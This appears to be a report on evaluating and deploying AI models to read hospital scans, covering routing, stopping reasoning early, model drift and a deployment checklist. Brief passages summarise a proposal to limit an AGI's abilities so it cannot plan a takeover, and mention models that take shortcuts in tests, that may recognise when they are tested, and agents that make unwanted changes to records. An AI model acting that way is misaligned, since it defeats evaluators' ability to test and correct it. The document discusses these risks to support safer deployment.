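With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 points at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, because both models will probably fail. A router that maximises this score therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the stronger model. The researchers would still send them there because they think users would want the better model to try, and they accept that this is a judgment.

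*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) describes a question on which the small and the large model gave the same wrong answer, so choosing between them could not help. It recommends that a system tell the user when no available model is confident, instead of quietly returning the cheaper model's answer. A hospital has the better option of sending such a case to a radiologist.

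Routing may also add little once the hospital has picked good models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. The researchers built their own router for these two models. It avoided the faults of the commercial routers but was no more accurate than choosing at random. They used test questions instead of real traffic and generated each answer once, so small differences are uncertain.

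Research routers have the same trouble. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect router, which would pick a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. Hard questions, which only a few models could answer, made up 9% to 43% of each set but accounted for more than half of this gap. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Ten times as much training data, combined with larger and better-trained routers, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

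A router can perform much worse on medical questions. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a router chose the right model for 78.7% of questions like those in its training, but for only 39.2% of a set of medical questions. It sent hard questions to the small model 621 times and an easy question to the large model once. The small model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training questions, so a router trained for accuracy could do well by picking it almost every time. The router also relied mainly on the length of the question, which could mislead it in a hospital, where a short request can easily accompany a difficult scan.

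The 2026 survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* reports that most routing methods combine errors and running costs in one score. Such a score cannot distinguish a safe but wasteful choice from a cheap one that gives a wrong answer. The survey also warns that a router goes out of date whenever a model in its pool changes.

A simple fixed rule may work better than a trained router. The hospital knows before the reading whether an image came from a bedside machine or the main X-ray room, so it can test each group at every effort level. If bedside images do best at high effort and the others at medium, staff can set that rule and check it. The rule fails when the groups don't match real difficulty, in which case the test would show similar results for both groups at each effort level.

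### Stopping when further reasoning no longer helps

A router has only the question to go on, but a decision made during reasoning can also use the reasoning so far. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how much that could help. They ran six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and collected 16 chains of thought for each question. They cut each chain at regular points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut.

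On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its peak. Finishing the chain instead of stopping there lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. A larger share of reasoning after the peak did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 79% of the reasoning came after the peak, but finishing lowered accuracy by less than two points. On graduate-level science questions, 61% came after the peak, and finishing lowered accuracy by 17 points.

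The researchers then calculated the best results three strategies could achieve if the right answers were known in advance. Finishing every chain gave 72.3% accuracy.

| Strategy | Highest possible accuracy | Reasoning allowance needed to match finishing every chain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose no reasoning or full reasoning for each question | 73% | 71.4% |
| Choose a token limit for each question | 76% | 35.0% |
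| Choose a stopping point for each chain | 81% | 14.2% |

Stopping each chain separately could help most because chains differ so much. Two chains from the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share of their reasoning that came after the peak. A shared token limit therefore stops some chains too early and others too late.

The researchers also tested one published method for each strategy, and all three fell short of their ceilings. The ceilings are probably a little too high, because the best of several noisy measurements usually looks better than it is. With four answers per cut instead of 16, the estimated loss from finishing rose from 9.0 to 11.1 points, so a more precise measurement would probably put it below 9. The researchers tested only small and medium-sized models.

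A stopping rule can also fail badly by ending the reasoning too early. With no reasoning, the models averaged 36% accuracy, about half their usual score. If the rule accepts an early, confident mistake, the model has no chance to correct it. Most hospitals cannot apply such a rule, because many providers hide the chain of thought and offer only an effort setting. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could apply one, but it should count the correct answers lost as well as the tokens saved.

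Another approach is to start with little effort and add more only after a check fails. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) tests this with agents that edit software. The method estimates which files and steps a task needs, makes the smallest edit that could work, and widens the search if the edit fails a test. On 121 simulated edits, it succeeded every time and cost 85% less than the strongest cautious method and 16% less than a method that already adjusted how much it read. The savings in real use are uncertain because most of the evidence comes from a simulator built so that every agent could make the edit, but a smaller trial with GPT-4o on a real project also found savings.

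The approach depends on a reliable check. A wrong code edit will often fail the software's tests, but a wrong reading of a scan looks the same as a correct one. The nearest substitute is to raise the effort when two runs disagree and defer if they still disagree, but this misses any error that both runs make.

### Tools and repeated runs

Some errors come from tasks that require exactness and that an ordinary program does better, such as tracking the state of circuit breakers. In the scan example, a program can measure the gap between the lung and the chest wall and compare it with the clinical cutoff.

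A tool can give a wrong result if the model gives it the wrong input. If the model marks a skin fold as the edge of the lung, the program will measure the wrong gap, and the decimal places may make the reading look more reliable than it is. The model may also skip the tool at low effort. The hospital should have its software call the measuring program every time and show the marked points to the radiologist. It should give the model tools that can change records only if the job needs them.

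Running the model several times and combining the results can also remove errors, but Hägele and colleagues found that this reduces only the errors that vary between runs. If 12 of the 20 errors at medium effort happen on every run, voting across runs could at best lower the cost from 1,080 to 680 per 1,000 scans, which would put the system ahead of the radiologist. If 19 recur, the cost stays above 1,000 however many times the hospital runs the model.

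For an action that cannot be undone, such as sending a referral, the runs can only produce proposals, and a person should approve one before anything happens.

### Limiting capability on purpose

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed deliberately keeping an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as versatile as a person, at or below human ability so that people would not lose control of it. They would limit its storage to 10 gigabytes, because more could hold an offline copy of Wikipedia. They would also slow its handling of complicated choices, prevent it from rewriting its own code, and build in human biases, such as a tendency to plan badly, which would make it harder for the system to plan a takeover.

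Trazzi and Yampolskiy list several weaknesses in the proposal. It assumes that developers will first reach AGI by imitating the brain with neural networks. A system under such tight limits may not be generally intelligent at all, and preventing it from improving itself may conflict with keeping it open to correction. The design also offers no way to build a safe system that is more capable than people.

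The proposal addresses the risk of losing control of a system, not the risk of misreading scans, and some of the biases it suggests would cause misreadings. A bias towards authority would make the system more likely to accept a senior doctor's mistake, and a bias towards inaction would make it more likely to leave a collapsed lung unmarked.

The hospital can also estimate the harm from using a weaker system. In the example, moving from the large model at medium effort to the small one at low effort adds 30 errors and 70 deferrals per 1,000 scans, which together are as bad as 1,570 deferrals. Suppose the large model also works as an agent, and each unwanted change it makes to patient records is as bad as 100 deferrals. The small model would have to make about 16 fewer of these changes per 1,000 scans to be worth using. Taking away the agent's permission to change records would prevent them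 without adding any misreadings. The small model might not reduce them at all, since some weaker models took far more shortcuts in tests than the strongest ones.

The better argument for a weaker model is that it may be easier to test, because it may be less likely to recognise a test. This matters most for agents with wide access, and less for a program that can only return a reading, because the hospital can compare its readings with later diagnoses.

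A narrow tool limits what the system can do, which is usually better than limiting how well it does it. A program that can return only "collapse", "no collapse" or "defer" has few ways to fail, and the hospital can test each of them. However, it will not report a tumour on the same scan, which a general model might. Specialisation also does not guarantee accuracy or caution, as the medical models in the radiology test showed.

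### When no configuration is good enough

The hospital should not deploy a system that costs more than its current practice. By day, medium effort costs 1,080 and radiologists cost 1,000, so on these figures the hospital should keep using radiologists. But a test on 1,000 scans is too small to settle a difference this small. The test found 20 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 31 per 1,000 scans, which puts the cost between about 700 and 1,600. The hospital needs more cases to tell which option is better, and until then it has no good reason to change.

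Deferring more scans may improve the result. Suppose the 100 answered scans that the system is least certain about contain five of the 20 errors. Deferring those 100 scans lowers the cost to 930, which is better than the radiologists alone. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its errors, those scans would contain only about two errors, and deferring them would barely change the cost.

A system can also be unacceptable even if it beats the average. If it misses large lung collapses more often than radiologists do, and the deferral rule does not catch them, the hospital should not use it for that work. The same applies if the plan depends on a human check that catches few errors, or if an agent could do serious harm that limits on its access rights cannot prevent.

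The hospital can then give the system a smaller job, such as triage. It can also run the system but hide its readings from staff, which collects cases for the next test without affecting any patient.

An AI system should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, because refusing to deploy it also has downsides. A clinic with no radiologist may have to send scans away and wait two days for a reading, so a deferral there could count as 10 or more. At 10, medium effort totals 1,800 per 1,000 scans, and sending every scan away totals 10,000.

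### How long a test result lasts

A test result describes one configuration at one time, and the hospital may not control when that configuration changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied this problem with models that decided how much to invest in startups. Only the founder's name and university varied between otherwise identical pitches, so any difference in the amounts showed a bias. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all.

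By the second test, a year after the first, two of the four original models had been retired by their providers and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its pattern of biases had changed (p = 0.005). Its advantage for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. None of the nine biases changed significantly on its own under the strictest test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern. Facchini could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or only how it ran the model.

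A replacement model can also keep a bias in a different form. DeepSeek's older model gave elite graduates about €30,400 more than others when it funded both. Its successor gave them only €9,400 more, but the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. A new scan reader might misread fewer bedside images because it defers most of them, so the hospital should compare both errors and deferrals for each group.

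Providers decide how much notice customers get before a model is withdrawn. Facchini compared the notice providers promise for generally available models with the notice they gave for the models in the study.

| Provider | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No withdrawal to compare |
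| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |

None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced the change in its online changelog, not in the model's responses. Facchini's study covers one task outside medicine, and one person classified the providers' documents. Even so, three months is a short time to test a new model on thousands of scans and then with staff who need weeks to get used to it. The hospital should start testing a likely successor before the provider announces that it is withdrawing the current model. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers decides for itself when to change it.

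Changes to reasoning effort can be just as hard to notice. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium on March 4, 2026, to reduce delays. Its tests had shown only slightly lower performance on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users complained.

Two other changes made the tool worse in the same period. A fault deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, and a new instruction to keep answers short lowered one test score by 3%. The fault had passed several reviews and automated tests, and the instruction had passed weeks of testing. None of this affected customers who connected to the models directly. The hospital can protect itself from a changed default by setting the effort level in every request, but it needs its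 own regular checks to find problems like the other two.

### What should trigger a new test

The hospital should stay on one exact model version where the provider allows it, and record which model answered each request. Facchini recommends repeating the test after a withdrawal notice, a redirected model name or a change in the provider's system identifier. A new effort scale or default, prompt, tool or deferral threshold is also a reason to repeat it. The hospital should keep the test's own instructions and scoring rules unchanged, because otherwise it cannot tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

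A change in the mix of cases can do as much damage as a new model. Suppose the system misreads 8% of bedside scans and 1.33% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 scans come from the bedside, it makes about 20 errors. If a new ward raises that number to 300, it makes about 33, and the cost rises from 1,080 to about 1,750, even though the system is the same. A new scanner or a different group of patients can have a similar effect.

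Errors take time to find because the hospital has to wait for confirmed diagnoses, but it can track the deferral rate daily. At a steady 8%, 1,000 scans should produce about 80 deferrals and would rarely produce more than 100 by chance, so a count of 110 is a reason to investigate. A fall matters too, since it may mean the system has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The hospital should also rerun a private set of past scans every week or so and check which readings have changed. If clearly more have changed than changed by chance in earlier reruns, the hospital can return to its previous configuration, or to radiologists if the provider has withdrawn that configuration. It should repeat the full test at set intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.

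### A checklist in order

1. Define the system's job and list what each kind of error would do to a patient.
2. Decide how many deferrals an error is worth, with separate figures for times or places where deferral costs more.
3. Work out the highest acceptable error rate and how many cases a test needs to show it.
4. Measure how well staff do the job without the system.
5. Collect test cases that include hard, rare and severe ones, with the clutter of real records, and keep some private.
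6. Choose models to test by how they handle the errors that matter, not by overall rank.
7. Run each model several times at every effort level, and count the right answers lost as well as those gained.
8. Set the deferral threshold from observed error rates, not from the model's stated confidence.
9. Test the system against persistent users, hostile text and tempting shortcuts, and remove any access it does not need.
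10. Plant known errors and measure how many staff catch.
11. Calculate the cost of each configuration and of working without the system, then confirm the cheapest on new cases.
12. If none is clearly better than present practice, give the system a smaller job or do not deploy it.
13. Record the model version, effort level, prompt, tools and threshold, and log which model gives each answer.
14. Watch the deferral rate, rerun the private cases regularly, and repeat the full test after any change in the model, its settings or the patients.
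15. Keep staff in practice so that they can take over, and set the date of the next review.
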